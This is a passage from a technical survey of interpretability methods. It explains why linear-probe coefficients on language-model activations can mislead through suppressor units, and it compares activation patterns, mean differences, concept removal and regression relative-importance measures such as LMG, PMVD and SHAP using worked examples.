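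With more units, a suppressor can have the largest coefficient. Suppose ten units each equal s + d plus independent noise of variance 1, and an eleventh equals d. The ten share the weight for s, so each gets a coefficient of 1/11, or 0.09. The eleventh, the only unit that holds no trace of the concept, cancels d in the other ten and gets −10/11, or −0.91. Even after standardizing, its coefficient is nearly six times as large in magnitude as any other.

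Replacing coefficients with a more elaborate explanation method doesn't necessarily help. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) mathematically analyzed a range of popular methods on a similar two-variable problem and found that most of them gave the suppressor some importance when the noise was correlated.

### Filter and pattern

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that people tend to confuse. The *filter* is the probe's coefficient vector w, which says how to combine the units to read the concept out. The *pattern* says how each unit's activation changes with the concept. They prove that every linear probe has exactly one corresponding pattern, given by

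a = Σw / Var(score),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the units. Entry i of Σw is the covariance between unit i and the probe's score, so a_i is the slope one would get by predicting unit i's activation from the score. In the example, the score has a variance of 1, and

Σw = (2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

The correction removes the suppressor completely. The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is unrealistic for a language model's activations.

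Neuroscientists now use this correction routinely. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to the weights of a model that predicts behaviour from brain connections.

### What a penalty does to the correction

The result was clean because the score contained no noise. Probes on language models almost always have a penalty, which usually leaves some noise in the score. We use the same loss and penalties as in the previous section.

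With a ridge penalty of 1, the equations become 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 0, which give w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = −0.2. The score is 0.4(s + d) − 0.2d = 0.4s + 0.2d. The score still contains d, so unit 2 is correlated with it. Σw is (0.8 − 0.2, 0.4 − 0.2) = (0.6, 0.2).

In the lasso fit, the covariance with the remaining error is λ for unit 1 and −λ for unit 2, because unit 2's coefficient is negative. This gives 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 − λ and w₁ + w₂ = λ, so w₁ = 1 − 2λ and w₂ = 3λ − 1. At λ = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.8 and −0.7. Unit 2's coefficient reaches zero at λ = 1/3 and stays at zero for any larger λ.

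| Probe | Coefficients | Score | Correlation of score with s | Σw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, −1) | s | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.4s + 0.2d | 0.89 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | (0.8, −0.7) | 0.8s + 0.1d | 0.99 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Lasso, λ = 1/3 | (0.33, 0) | 0.33s + 0.33d | 0.71 | (0.67, 0.33) |

The last row has the most accurate coefficients and the least accurate pattern. Once the lasso drops unit 2, the score is half noise, and the pattern's value for unit 2 is half its value for unit 1. Dropping unit 2, the suppressor, also makes the probe much less accurate, so a researcher who tunes the penalty for prediction would tend to keep that unit.

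A strong ridge penalty has a similar effect. At λ = 10 the ratio of the coefficients is 11 to −1, which is close to the truth, while the ratio of the entries of Σw is 2.1 to 1. Applying the correction to a heavily penalised probe can therefore make a ranking worse. Haufe and colleagues note that, in general, noise left in the score makes noisy channels show up in the pattern, and that researchers should therefore check how well a probe predicts before they interpret its pattern.

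Their simulations were more encouraging. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each, with 64 channels arranged in a square. Two corners contained the signal, and a much stronger disturbance affected one of those corners and a third. They fitted logistic regressions with no penalty, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty, with penalty strengths chosen by cross-validation. All three gave large weights to the corner that contained only the disturbance, consistently across datasets. The coefficients correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. After the correction, all three correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. However, these probes had about 16 examples per channel, whereas probes on language models often have fewer examples than units.

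### The correction amounts to a mean difference

*Linear discriminant analysis* is the best possible classifier when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix C. If Δ is the difference between the class means, its coefficients are w = C⁻¹Δ. Multiplying by C gives

Cw = CC⁻¹Δ = Δ.

The pattern is the difference in means, Δ. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix of all examples together gives a vector in the same direction. That matrix is C + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ, where p is the share of positive examples, and multiplying it by w gives Δ times the number 1 + p(1 − p)ΔᵀC⁻¹Δ.

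Haufe and colleagues illustrate this with two channels whose class means differ by 3 and 0. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The coefficients are in a ratio of 1 to 2, so the channel without any information about the class has twice the weight of the other. Multiplying (1, 2) by the covariance matrix C gives (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which is proportional to the difference in means. The ratio of 1 to 2 is partly an effect of scale, though. Multiplying each coefficient by its channel's standard deviation within a class gives 1.01 and 0.77, so the second channel, the suppressor, then ranks below the first.

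The same identity holds for least squares without a penalty. Each unit has the same covariance with the score as with the label, because the probe's errors are uncorrelated with every unit. Correcting the coefficients of such a probe therefore only undoes the fit, and a researcher can get the same ranking by subtracting one class average from the other. For logistic and penalised probes, the two covariances are only approximately equal. Where they differ, the mean difference is usually the safer choice, because noise left in the score can't affect it. In the signal-plus-noise example, the units' covariances with s are (1, 0) whatever the penalty.

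In language models, the approximation seems to be very good. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the vectors for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, covering 25 tasks and three layers. The median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 (1 means they point in the same direction). The median cosine between the coefficients and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The coefficients were also less stable. When each probe was fitted five times on overlapping parts of the data, the two least similar sets of coefficients had a median cosine of 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns and the mean differences. Some of the agreement between patterns and mean differences may come from a few residual-stream coordinates with very large values, which can dominate both.

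A mean difference depends on a unit's scale. Dividing each unit's covariance with the label by the standard deviations of both gives a correlation, which does not depend on scale. But a correlation also falls when a unit contains a lot of noise. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation, ranking channels by correlation recovered the true pattern less well (0.87), because it understated the corner where signal and disturbance overlapped. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a huge disturbance with a slight, accidental relation to the label dominates the covariances. Correlation is more relevant than the mean difference to the claim that a unit is predictive, since noise in a unit makes it a worse predictor.

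### The pattern hides what the probe reads

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a reason to compute a pattern from a probe even though the mean difference is so close to it. They argue that the label describes the task whereas the score describes the classifier, so someone who wants to explain a classifier's behaviour, including its mistakes, should use the score. For an auditor, this would make sense when the probe itself is used as an alarm and the auditor wants to know which units tend to be active when it goes off.

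Even then, the pattern doesn't show which units the probe reads. The coefficients affect the pattern only through the probe's scores, so two probes with the same scores have the same pattern even if their coefficients differ. In the three-unit model from the first section, units A and B have the same value on every request, so the pattern gives them equal weight whether the probe reads only A or only B.

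Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023), in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, showed this with brain scans. They trained two linear models to predict people's ages from 2,600 scans. One used only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, and the other used only one hemisphere. Their errors were within 6% of those of a model that used the whole brain. After the correction, the two models' patterns looked nearly the same, and each included regions outside its model's input. Mauri and colleagues conclude that the correction is highly misleading about how a model makes its predictions.

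They are right about that use, but the same property makes patterns more stable than coefficients. Cavus and colleagues fitted L1 and L2 probes to the same questions, and the two probes had few top neurons in common. If the probes gave similar scores, their patterns would nearly agree. This wouldn't settle which neurons to select, because the patterns would mark the neurons on both lists of top neurons, along with every other neuron that varies with the score.

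### Removing a concept

The distinction matters when researchers try to remove a concept from a model's activations. They often do this by *projecting out* a direction, which means subtracting each activation vector's component along that direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that projecting out the pattern removes all the information about the concept that a new linear probe could read, while projecting out the filter leaves some of it.

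The two units from before show why. Their activations are (s + d, d). The filter (1, −1) reads s, and projecting it out subtracts s/2 from unit 1 and adds s/2 to unit 2:

(s + d, d) − (s/2)(1, −1) = (s/2 + d, s/2 + d).

After this removal, each unit has a correlation of 0.45 with s, including unit 2, which had none before. The original probe can't detect this, because it now gives every example a score of zero. Projecting out the pattern (1, 0) instead leaves (0, d), which contains no trace of s. But it also deletes the disturbance d from unit 1, and the model may need d there for something else. A method called LEACE avoids this by measuring s with the filter and subtracting it along the pattern. Here it subtracts s·(1, 0) and leaves (d, d).

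In general, removing a unit-length direction u leaves a covariance between the activations and the concept that is proportional to a − u(u·a), where a is the pattern. This is zero only if u points along a. The result applies only to linear information. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at one layer of an image model that was still training, a nonlinear probe at that layer could still detect the concept with an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect it again within two layers.

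The algebra applies to any model, but their experiment comparing the two directions used images, not text. They trained classifiers to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the bird, and penalised the classifiers for relying on the background. When the penalty acted along the filter of a discriminant analysis, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. When it acted along the mean difference, in the same kind of setup, that accuracy rose above 94%.

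Fel and colleagues also got good results with mean differences in language models, but those experiments don't isolate the effect of the choice of direction. For instance, a model rewarded during training with a mean-difference direction became less harmful than one rewarded with probes, at the same level of usefulness. But the direction was applied to a frozen copy of the model, while the probes were continually updated, so the advantage may have come from the freezing.

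### Encoders and decoders

Fel and colleagues also point out that a sparse autoencoder contains both filters and patterns. Its encoder computes a feature's activation from the model's activations, so each row of the encoder is a filter. Its decoder writes the feature back as a dictionary column, which is a pattern. The researchers recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to identify its direction in the model.

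We can rewrite the signal-plus-noise example as a small autoencoder if we ignore the requirement that features be non-negative. The activations are s·(1, 0) + d·(1, 1), so the dictionary columns are (1, 0) for the signal and (1, 1) for the disturbance. To recover s, the encoder has to subtract unit 2 from unit 1, so its row for the signal is (1, −1). Someone who used the encoder to find which neurons make up the signal feature would therefore include unit 2, even though its decoder weight for that feature is zero.

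A probe trained on these two features instead of the two units would have coefficients of 1 and 0. It needs no suppressor because the autoencoder has already separated the signal from the disturbance. This is a reason to rank features instead of units, but it depends on the autoencoder having learned the right dictionary. If the signal feature also contains some of the disturbance, as in the mixed features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when too few features were active, the probe again has a disturbance to subtract.

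### By-products and confounds

The obvious objection to patterns is that they mark too many units, since a pattern has a non-zero entry for every unit that varies with the label, whatever the reason. In Llorente-Saguer's original data, where punctuation revealed which instructions were harmful, units that respond to full stops would have had large mean differences. So would units that merely react to the concept, such as neurons that become active because the model is about to refuse.

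Haufe and colleagues accept that no pattern can separate processes that occur together. They reply that the pattern still correctly marks units that are statistically related to the label. Coefficients can't separate such processes either, since a probe will use full stops as readily as harm if both predict the label. Coefficients can also mark units with no relation to the label.

The reply is mostly convincing, but it understates what coefficients can do. As with the hallucination neurons discussed earlier, a unit gets a coefficient of zero when its correlation with a better predictor fully accounts for its difference between the classes. A probe can therefore remove some by-products that a mean difference would keep, but it can't show which unit is the by-product, since the unit with no weight may be the cause. Researchers have to address confounds through the data. Fel and colleagues'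 derivation assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the examples used to estimate the direction, and researchers can try to approximate this with matched pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.

### Which claims the two vectors support

A large entry in the pattern is evidence that a unit is *predictive* if the entry is still large on new examples and relative to the unit's spread. The suppressor shows that a large coefficient is not such evidence. The simplest way to check a coefficient ranking is to compute the AUC of each top unit by itself. A value near 0.5 suggests a suppressor, although a unit whose activation moves in both directions when the concept is present can also have an AUC near 0.5.

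Neither vector shows that the concept is located in a unit. The pattern marks all copies of a signal, and the filter divides the weight among them depending on the penalty. Suppressors also complicate the usual test for location, which is to refit the probe without the unit and see whether it gets worse. Without unit 2, the correlation between score and signal falls from 1 to 0.71, and no other unit can compensate. By that test the concept would seem to be partly in unit 2, and a method that divides explained variance according to what each unit adds would also attribute some of it to unit 2. A claim of location therefore needs evidence that the unit predicts the concept on its own and that the probe gets worse without it.

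A pattern entry of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a unit, because the model may use the unit to cancel noise, as a probe can. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues examined the neurons of the image network VGG16, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs. They compared each neuron's weights with a direction estimated from data, much as a pattern is, and found that the estimated direction captured more of the information in the neuron's input. They take this as a sign that the weights largely serve to cancel noise.

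Suppose a language model decides whether to refuse by computing unit 1 minus unit 2. Fixing unit 2 at zero would make the decision depend on s + d, and the model would start to refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words. The model would therefore be using unit 2, which has a large coefficient and a mean difference of zero. But the probe would have the same coefficients if the model ignored unit 2, so distinguishing the two cases would require an intervention.

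## Relative-importance measures from regression

Statisticians have argued for decades about how to compare correlated predictors, and they have proposed many *relative importance* measures to replace the raw coefficient. Most of these divide R², the share of the outcome's variance that a least-squares regression explains, among the predictors. Applied to a probe, such a measure would give each unit a portion of the probe's success. The measures fix some faults of coefficients, but they often give different results because they define importance differently.

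### Six measures

In the formulas below, r_i is unit i's correlation with the outcome, w_i is its raw coefficient, SD is a standard deviation, and R²(S) is the R² of a regression that uses only the units in the set S.

| Measure | Formula for unit i | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | r_i² | Variance that the unit explains as the only predictor |
| Standardized coefficient | β_i = w_i · SD(unit) / SD(outcome) | Change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when the unit rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed |
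| Pratt's product measure | β_i · r_i | The coefficient, scaled by the unit's own correlation with the outcome |
| LMG | Average of R²(S and i) − R²(S) over all orders, where S is the set of units that enter before i | Average gain in R² when the unit joins the regression |
| PMVD | The same average, with unequal weights for the orders | Average gain, counting mostly the orders in which strong predictors enter early |
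| Johnson's relative weight | Σ_j ℓ_ij² c_j² | Credit earned by uncorrelated stand-ins, passed back to the units that resemble them |

LMG is named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who proposed it in 1980. Researchers in several fields have since reinvented it, as Grömping (2007) recounts in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. LMG, also called *general dominance*, is a case of the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the units and the winnings are R². Barry Feldman later developed a variant called proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD).

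The earlier signal-plus-noise example illustrates how LMG works. Here the outcome is s, unit 1 is s + d, and unit 2 is d.

1. Fit a regression on every set of units. R² is 0 with no units, 0.5 with unit 1 alone, 0 with unit 2 alone and 1 with both.
2. Go through every order in which the units could enter, and record how much each one adds. If unit 1 enters first, it adds 0.5 and unit 2 then adds another 0.5. If unit 2 enters first, it adds 0 and unit 1 then adds 1.
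3. Average the additions for each unit. Unit 1 gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and unit 2 gets (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

PMVD averages the same additions to R² but gives the orders unequal weights. An order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the parts of R² left unexplained after each step except the last. When unit 1 enters first, 0.5 remains, which gives 1/0.5 = 2, and when unit 2 enters first, 1 remains, which gives 1/1 = 1. The weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, and unit 2's share is 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.33.

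Johnson's method avoids fitting a regression for every set:

1. Standardize the units and compute their correlation matrix R. In the example, the correlation is 0.71.
2. Replace the units X with uncorrelated variables Z that are as close to them as possible, using Z = X·R^(−1/2). Here z₁ has a correlation of 0.92 with unit 1 and 0.38 with unit 2, and z₂ has the reverse.
3. Regress the outcome on the new variables. Because they are uncorrelated, the squared coefficient c_j² is exactly the variance that z_j explains. These are 0.854 for z₁ and 0.146 for z₂.
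4. Pass the credit back. Unit i gets the fraction ℓ_ij² of z_j's credit, where ℓ_ij is the correlation between the two. Unit 2 gets 0.146 × 0.854 + 0.854 × 0.146, or about 0.25.

With two predictors, Johnson's weights are always the same as LMG. With more, they are an approximation.

### Why the measures disagree

The table gives the results for signal plus noise and for the near-duplicate pair A and B, which have a correlation of 0.95. The last four rows are percentages of R².

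| Measure | s + d | d | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.50 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Standardized coefficient | 1.41 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Pratt | 100% | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| LMG | 75% | 25% | 53% | 47% |
| Johnson | 75% | 25% | 53% | 47% |
| PMVD | 67% | 33% | 96% | 4% |

The squared correlation is the right measure for the claim that a unit is predictive, because it is calculated for each unit by itself. It is zero for the noise unit and nearly the same for A and B.

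The other measures take the remaining units into account in different ways. The noise unit, unit 2, adds nothing when it enters first and half of R² when it enters second. LMG averages the two, which gives the unit 25% of R². *HINT* (2022), a method for image models, uses Shapley values partly because they can give a high value to a channel that is useless for classification by itself but greatly helps other channels. This is sensible for finding which units the probe needs, but an auditor would be wrong to take the 25% as a sign that unit 2 contains the concept.

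Pratt's measure gives the noise unit a score of zero because it multiplies the unit's coefficient by its correlation with the outcome, which is zero. The score correctly identifies the suppressor, but it is an odd measure of the unit's contribution, since removing the unit lowers R² from 1 to 0.5.

LMG gives the near-duplicates shares of 53% and 47%, although their coefficients have a ratio of about 5 to 1. If the two label correlations swap, the shares swap too, but a reader can still see that the units are nearly tied. PMVD makes the imbalance worse. With two predictors, its shares are proportional to the squared standardized coefficients, so the ratio of about 5 to 1 becomes about 24 to 1.

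LMG does less well with more units. In the earlier example, ten units were noisy copies of s + d and an eleventh was equal to d. The eleventh had a standardized coefficient nearly six times as large as any other. LMG gives it 36% of R² and each of the others 6%, so the only unit that doesn't carry the concept still ranks first.

LMG can also rank exact copies too low. Suppose again that ten identical units each have a correlation of 0.60 with the label and that an eleventh, uncorrelated with them, has a correlation of 0.20. A copy adds 0.36 if it enters before the other nine and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.036. The eleventh unit always adds 0.04 and ranks first, although it is by far the weakest predictor. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) note in *Feature Importance* that, more generally, each of d identical predictors gets only 1/d of the Shapley value that a single copy would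 get. They reject the suggestion, which they attribute to earlier papers, that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation.

### The criteria in dispute

Statisticians have tried to choose among the measures by listing properties that a good one should have. Three of these separate the measures:

| Measure | Shares sum to R² | Never negative | Zero share for a zero coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
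| Squared correlation | no | yes | no |
| Squared standardized coefficient | no | yes | yes |
| Pratt | yes | no | yes |
| LMG | yes | yes | no |
| Johnson | yes | yes | no |
| PMVD | yes | yes | yes |

Grömping regards the first two properties as indispensable and rejects Pratt's measure because it can produce negative shares. This happens with the earlier pair of hallucination neurons, whose coefficients are 1.67 and −0.83, because the second neuron correlates positively with hallucination despite its negative coefficient. If half the answers are hallucinated, a least-squares probe gives Pratt shares of 133% and −33%. Defenders of the measure treat negative shares as a warning to investigate the cause before drawing conclusions. That advice is reasonable here, because a negative share shows that a unit's coefficient has the opposite sign to its correlation with hallucination.

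Feldman designed PMVD to meet the third criterion, which statisticians call *exclusion*. He considered a predictor with a zero coefficient to be spurious. In the other version of the hallucination example, where the coefficients are 1 and 0, PMVD gives the second neuron nothing, while LMG gives it 34%.

Grömping argues that exclusion, which gives a predictor with a zero coefficient a zero share, is reasonable for prediction but not for causal questions. If a predictor influences the outcome only through two others, its coefficient is zero once the regression includes them, yet changing it would change the outcome. If the two others influence the predictor instead, and it is only a by-product, a zero share is correct. The regression is the same in both cases. The first case could be an early neuron that causes hallucinations by switching on a later one, and the second a neuron that merely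 responds to the later one. LMG gives both a positive share, so it doesn't show which of them contributes to hallucinations. Grömping describes LMG's tendency to even out shares as a precaution against uncertainty about the causes.

Exclusion is a particularly bad rule for probes with an L1 penalty, because giving a zero share to every unit the penalty dropped would repeat the arbitrary choice that the measure was supposed to correct.

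PMVD also has practical drawbacks. In Grömping's simulated regressions with four predictors and 100 or 1,000 examples, PMVD's shares varied distinctly more than LMG's when the predictors were positively correlated. PMVD was more stable in some cases with zero coefficients, but Grömping preferred LMG overall on variability. As of 2015, a US patent also made the standard PMVD software unavailable to users in the United States.

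### Is there a right answer?

Grömping (2015) reviewed the field in *Variable importance in regression models* and concluded that there was "still no convincing theoretical basis" for any of the measures. Grömping considers some of them useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. An example with data on fertility in 182 Swiss provinces shows how crude this assessment can be. Apart from a measure that depends on the order of the predictors, all the measures ranked education first, and most ranked exam results second, but the share given to the second-ranked predictor varied greatly.

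The argument for LMG is that it uses the Shapley value, the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that the axioms were designed for dividing winnings among players, and that it isn't clear why they should apply to predictors. The axioms refer to every possible subset of predictors, although most subsets make poor models that nobody would use. They also require importance to be additive, which is doubtful when predictors interact. The resulting values are also hard to interpret, since a predictor whose share is ten times another's isn't ten times as important in any clear sense.

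The same criticisms apply to probes. When a unit enters early in a random order, its gain depends on how it combines with a few unrelated units. No one would train a probe on that combination alone, and the combination has no particular connection to how the language model computes.

Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the drop in prediction accuracy when one predictor is removed and the regression is refitted. This drop is close to zero for any predictor that the others can replace, so they divide it by the part of the predictor's variance that the others don't explain. In a linear model, the result equals the squared raw coefficient. They argue that the coefficient is a clear measure of importance in such a model, but acknowledge that this is debatable.

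So someone looking for an alternative to the coefficient can end up back at the coefficient. The two sides are asking different questions. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask how strongly the best prediction depends on a predictor when the others stay fixed. In the signal-plus-noise example, it depends equally on both units, and their measure gives each a value of 1. Those values describe the prediction correctly, but they aren't evidence that the second unit contains the signal. Like the raw coefficient, their measure also depends on scale.

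They are surely right that no formula can identify the important unit among exact copies. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), an earlier paper by the same two statisticians, argues that estimating the importance of one variable in a perfectly correlated set should be impossible, and that an infinitely wide confidence interval is appropriate. An LMG share of 1/d for each copy only reflects a rule for splitting ties, even though it looks like a precise finding.

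### How good are the fast approximations?

Exact LMG quickly becomes too slow as the number of predictors grows, so researchers often use Johnson's weights instead. In *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, Chang and Chen (2025) tested how closely such shortcuts match LMG. They generated 1 to 2.5 million artificial regressions for each number of predictors from 3 to 10, covering a much wider range of correlation patterns than earlier tests. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

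Johnson's weights had an average tau of 0.94 with 3 predictors and 0.88 with 10. Tau fell to about zero when the uncorrelated stand-ins were principal components, the directions along which the predictors vary most. This matters because some guides describe Johnson's method as a kind of principal components analysis, including *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012), an otherwise helpful guide to these measures.

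Chang and Chen found two situations in which the shortcuts fail. When the predictors mostly rise and fall together, every stand-in resembles every predictor about equally, so Johnson's method spreads credit too evenly, underrating strong predictors and overrating weak ones. An older method by Green, Carroll and DeSarbo, which passes credit back to the predictors according to regression coefficients instead of correlations, doesn't have this problem. But it tends to overrate any predictor that the others can predict almost perfectly, whatever the outcome variable is.

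Their guidance uses two numbers. The first is λ₁/√p, where p is the number of predictors and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. λ₁ is high when the predictors are correlated with each other. The second is VIF/p, where VIF is the largest variance inflation factor of any predictor. A predictor's variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² comes from regressing that predictor on the others.

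| | λ₁/√p below 1.5 | λ₁/√p at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VIF/p below 4 | Johnson | Green, Carroll and DeSarbo |
| VIF/p at least 4 | Johnson | Johnson, with caution |

The example with ten noisy copies and one noise unit falls in the upper right cell, with values of about 2.3 and 0.25. Johnson's method gives the noise unit 22% of R² and each copy 8%, compared with 36% and 6% for LMG. The approximation is poor here, but its error happens to make the ranking slightly less misleading. Chang and Chen treat LMG as the correct answer, so they explain how to approximate it but don't address whether an auditor should want it.

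Their conditions suggest that a large probe would be the worst case. With 348,160 neurons, λ₁/√p exceeds 1.5 when one direction accounts for more than about 0.25% of the standardized variance. When units outnumber examples, the other units can normally predict each unit perfectly, which makes its VIF infinite. However, the thresholds come from simulations with at most ten predictors, so they may not hold at that size.

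### Obstacles to using them on activations

Computing time is the most obvious obstacle. Exact LMG requires a regression for each non-empty subset of the p units, or 2^p − 1 regressions. Nathans and colleagues give the count as 1,023 for 10 predictors and 32,767 for 15. The count would be about 34 billion for the roughly 35 neurons that Gao and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B, and a 1,234-digit number for the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B.

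Sampling makes this manageable for moderately large sets of predictors. Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, average over randomly sampled orders and reuse most of the calculation between steps. With 1,000 predictors and a million training examples, their method took about four minutes on four graphics processors to reach an estimated overall error below 0.001. The computing time for each order grows with the cube of the number of predictors. On the same hardware, the same number of orders would take about four and a half hours for 4,096 coordinates and about 300 years for 348,160 neurons. An auditor could therefore estimate LMG for one layer's residual stream, but analyzing a whole model's neurons would require a different algorithm or a shortlist of those neurons.

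The lack of examples is a more serious problem. With 450 prompts, as in Tsatsos's study, a least-squares probe with an offset fits the labels perfectly after at most 449 coordinates, unless some coordinates are redundant. R² on the training data is then 1, and later coordinates can't increase it. The same would happen with random labels, and LMG would divide an R² of 1 among coordinates unrelated to the labels.

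Logistic probes don't have an R² in the usual sense. The general solution, *hierarchical partitioning*, replaces R² with another measure of fit, such as the improvement in log-likelihood over a probe without any units. But an unpenalised logistic probe reaches a perfect fit even sooner, after about 225 units for 450 prompts, even with coin-flip labels. An auditor can avoid the logistic loss by coding the labels as +1 and −1 and using least squares. This doesn't change what the units contain, but there are still too few examples.

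Bell and colleagues address overfitting by measuring R² on held-out examples. Their basic method requires at least as many examples as predictors, but they also give a version with a ridge penalty, which removes that requirement but makes the shares depend on the penalty. Shares can also be negative, because a unit that increases overfitting lowers R² on new data. In a small example with 50 training and 50 test examples, three correlated predictors had true coefficients of 2.1, 1.4 and 0.1, and their shares of a total R² of 0.92 were 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The third predictor's share was negative entirely because a regression on it alone, a model nobody would use, predicted worse than a constant guess of zero. Including it in the full regression did not worsen the predictions.

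All these problems are smaller with fewer units, so one option is to shortlist units first and then divide the credit among them. For the nine hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected with a fixed penalty, exact LMG would take only 512 regressions, counting the empty one. But the shares would describe only those nine neurons. In the near-duplicate example, A's LMG value is 0.36 if B isn't on the shortlist and 0.19 if it is. Most of the selected hallucination neurons had a correlated partner outside the list, so their shares could change a lot if the list were longer. A shortlist based on mean differences would also remove suppressors before LMG is computed, which helps in finding units that contain the concept but makes the shares a worse explanation of the probe.

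Another way is to treat each cluster of correlated units as a single player. If the ten copies in the earlier example form one cluster, LMG gives it 0.36 and the eleventh unit 0.04, which corrects the ranking. The calculation is also small when there are few players. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) divides a probe's performance among just nine positions in the sentence, by masking the words at different combinations of positions. Grouping neurons would make LMG similarly practical, but it would rank clusters rather than individual neurons, and the ranking would depend on how the auditor drew the clusters.

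### Two numbers instead of one share

An auditor may learn more from the ends of the LMG average than from the average itself. These are the variance that a unit explains alone and the variance that it adds when every other unit is already in the regression. For p units they need only about 2p regressions. The difference between them shows how the unit relates to the others:

| Unit | R² alone | R² added last | Difference |
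|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the near-duplicate pair | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| One of ten exact copies | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Weak but independent eleventh unit | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Noise unit d, paired with s + d | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

A large positive difference means other units contain the same information, and a negative one means the unit's usefulness depends on combining it with others. LMG does not distinguish these cases. It gives the noise unit 0.25, the same value it would give an independent unit that explains a quarter of the variance both alone and when added last.

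Nathans and colleagues recommend using several measures together for similar reasons. They identify a suppressor by averaging its contribution separately for regressions of each size. An ordinary predictor usually adds less as more predictors are included, while a suppressor adds almost nothing at first and more later. In the example with ten noisy copies, the noise unit adds 0 by itself, 0.17 after one other unit and 0.43 after all ten. Johnson's relative weights always sum to exactly R², as they do in the signal-plus-noise example, so Nathans and colleagues are wrong to suggest that a sum above R² can reveal suppression.

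In a probe on a whole layer, almost every unit will probably add close to nothing when it enters last, because thousands of other units are already in the regression. These near-zero contributions would be useless for ranking units, but they would be direct evidence against claims that the concept is located in particular units.

### What researchers have applied to language models

No published study appears to have used LMG, PMVD or Johnson's weights to rank the units in a probe on a language model. The closest work uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which uses the same Shapley formula as LMG but usually divides a single prediction instead of R². Bell and colleagues stress that the two tasks are very different.

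For a linear probe, SHAP adds very little to the coefficients. In the common version that treats the units as if they varied independently, unit i's SHAP value for an example is

w_i · (x_i − average of x_i).

Researchers then rank units by their average absolute SHAP value, which is |w_i| times the unit's average distance from its mean. For normally distributed activations, that distance is about 0.80 standard deviations, so the ranking is the same as for standardized coefficients. In the signal-plus-noise example, the averages are 1.13 and 0.80, and the noise unit again looks important. Replacing a coefficient ranking with a SHAP ranking therefore has mostly the same effect as standardizing the coefficients.

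*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of neurons in a model of tabular data, uses this kind of ranking as a baseline and notes that, for a logistic probe, it is equivalent to several simpler gradient-based methods. Its other baseline fits a separate probe to each neuron and picks the neuron whose probe fits best. This is similar to ranking by squared correlation, and it can't select a pure suppressor.

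*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to probes on 32,768 SAE features. An L1 penalty leaves its linear probe with about 1,400 non-zero coefficients. The study adds a small nonlinear probe because SHAP and the gradient-based methods being compared reduce to the same formulas on a linear one. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses SHAP to find which attention heads matter most to a logistic regression that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. In both papers, the SHAP values describe only how the probe uses a feature or head, not how the language model uses it.

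Other researchers apply the Shapley formula to the model itself. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) disables many combinations of components, including the experts of the mixture-of-experts language model Mixtral-8×7B, and averages each component's effect on the output. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) does something similar with attention heads and tests of grammar. Averaging over combinations helps when either of two components is enough for a behaviour. Removing one at a time then changes nothing, so both seem unused, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit because removing one matters whenever the other is already gone.

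## Tests on grammatical, visual and other clearly labelled concepts
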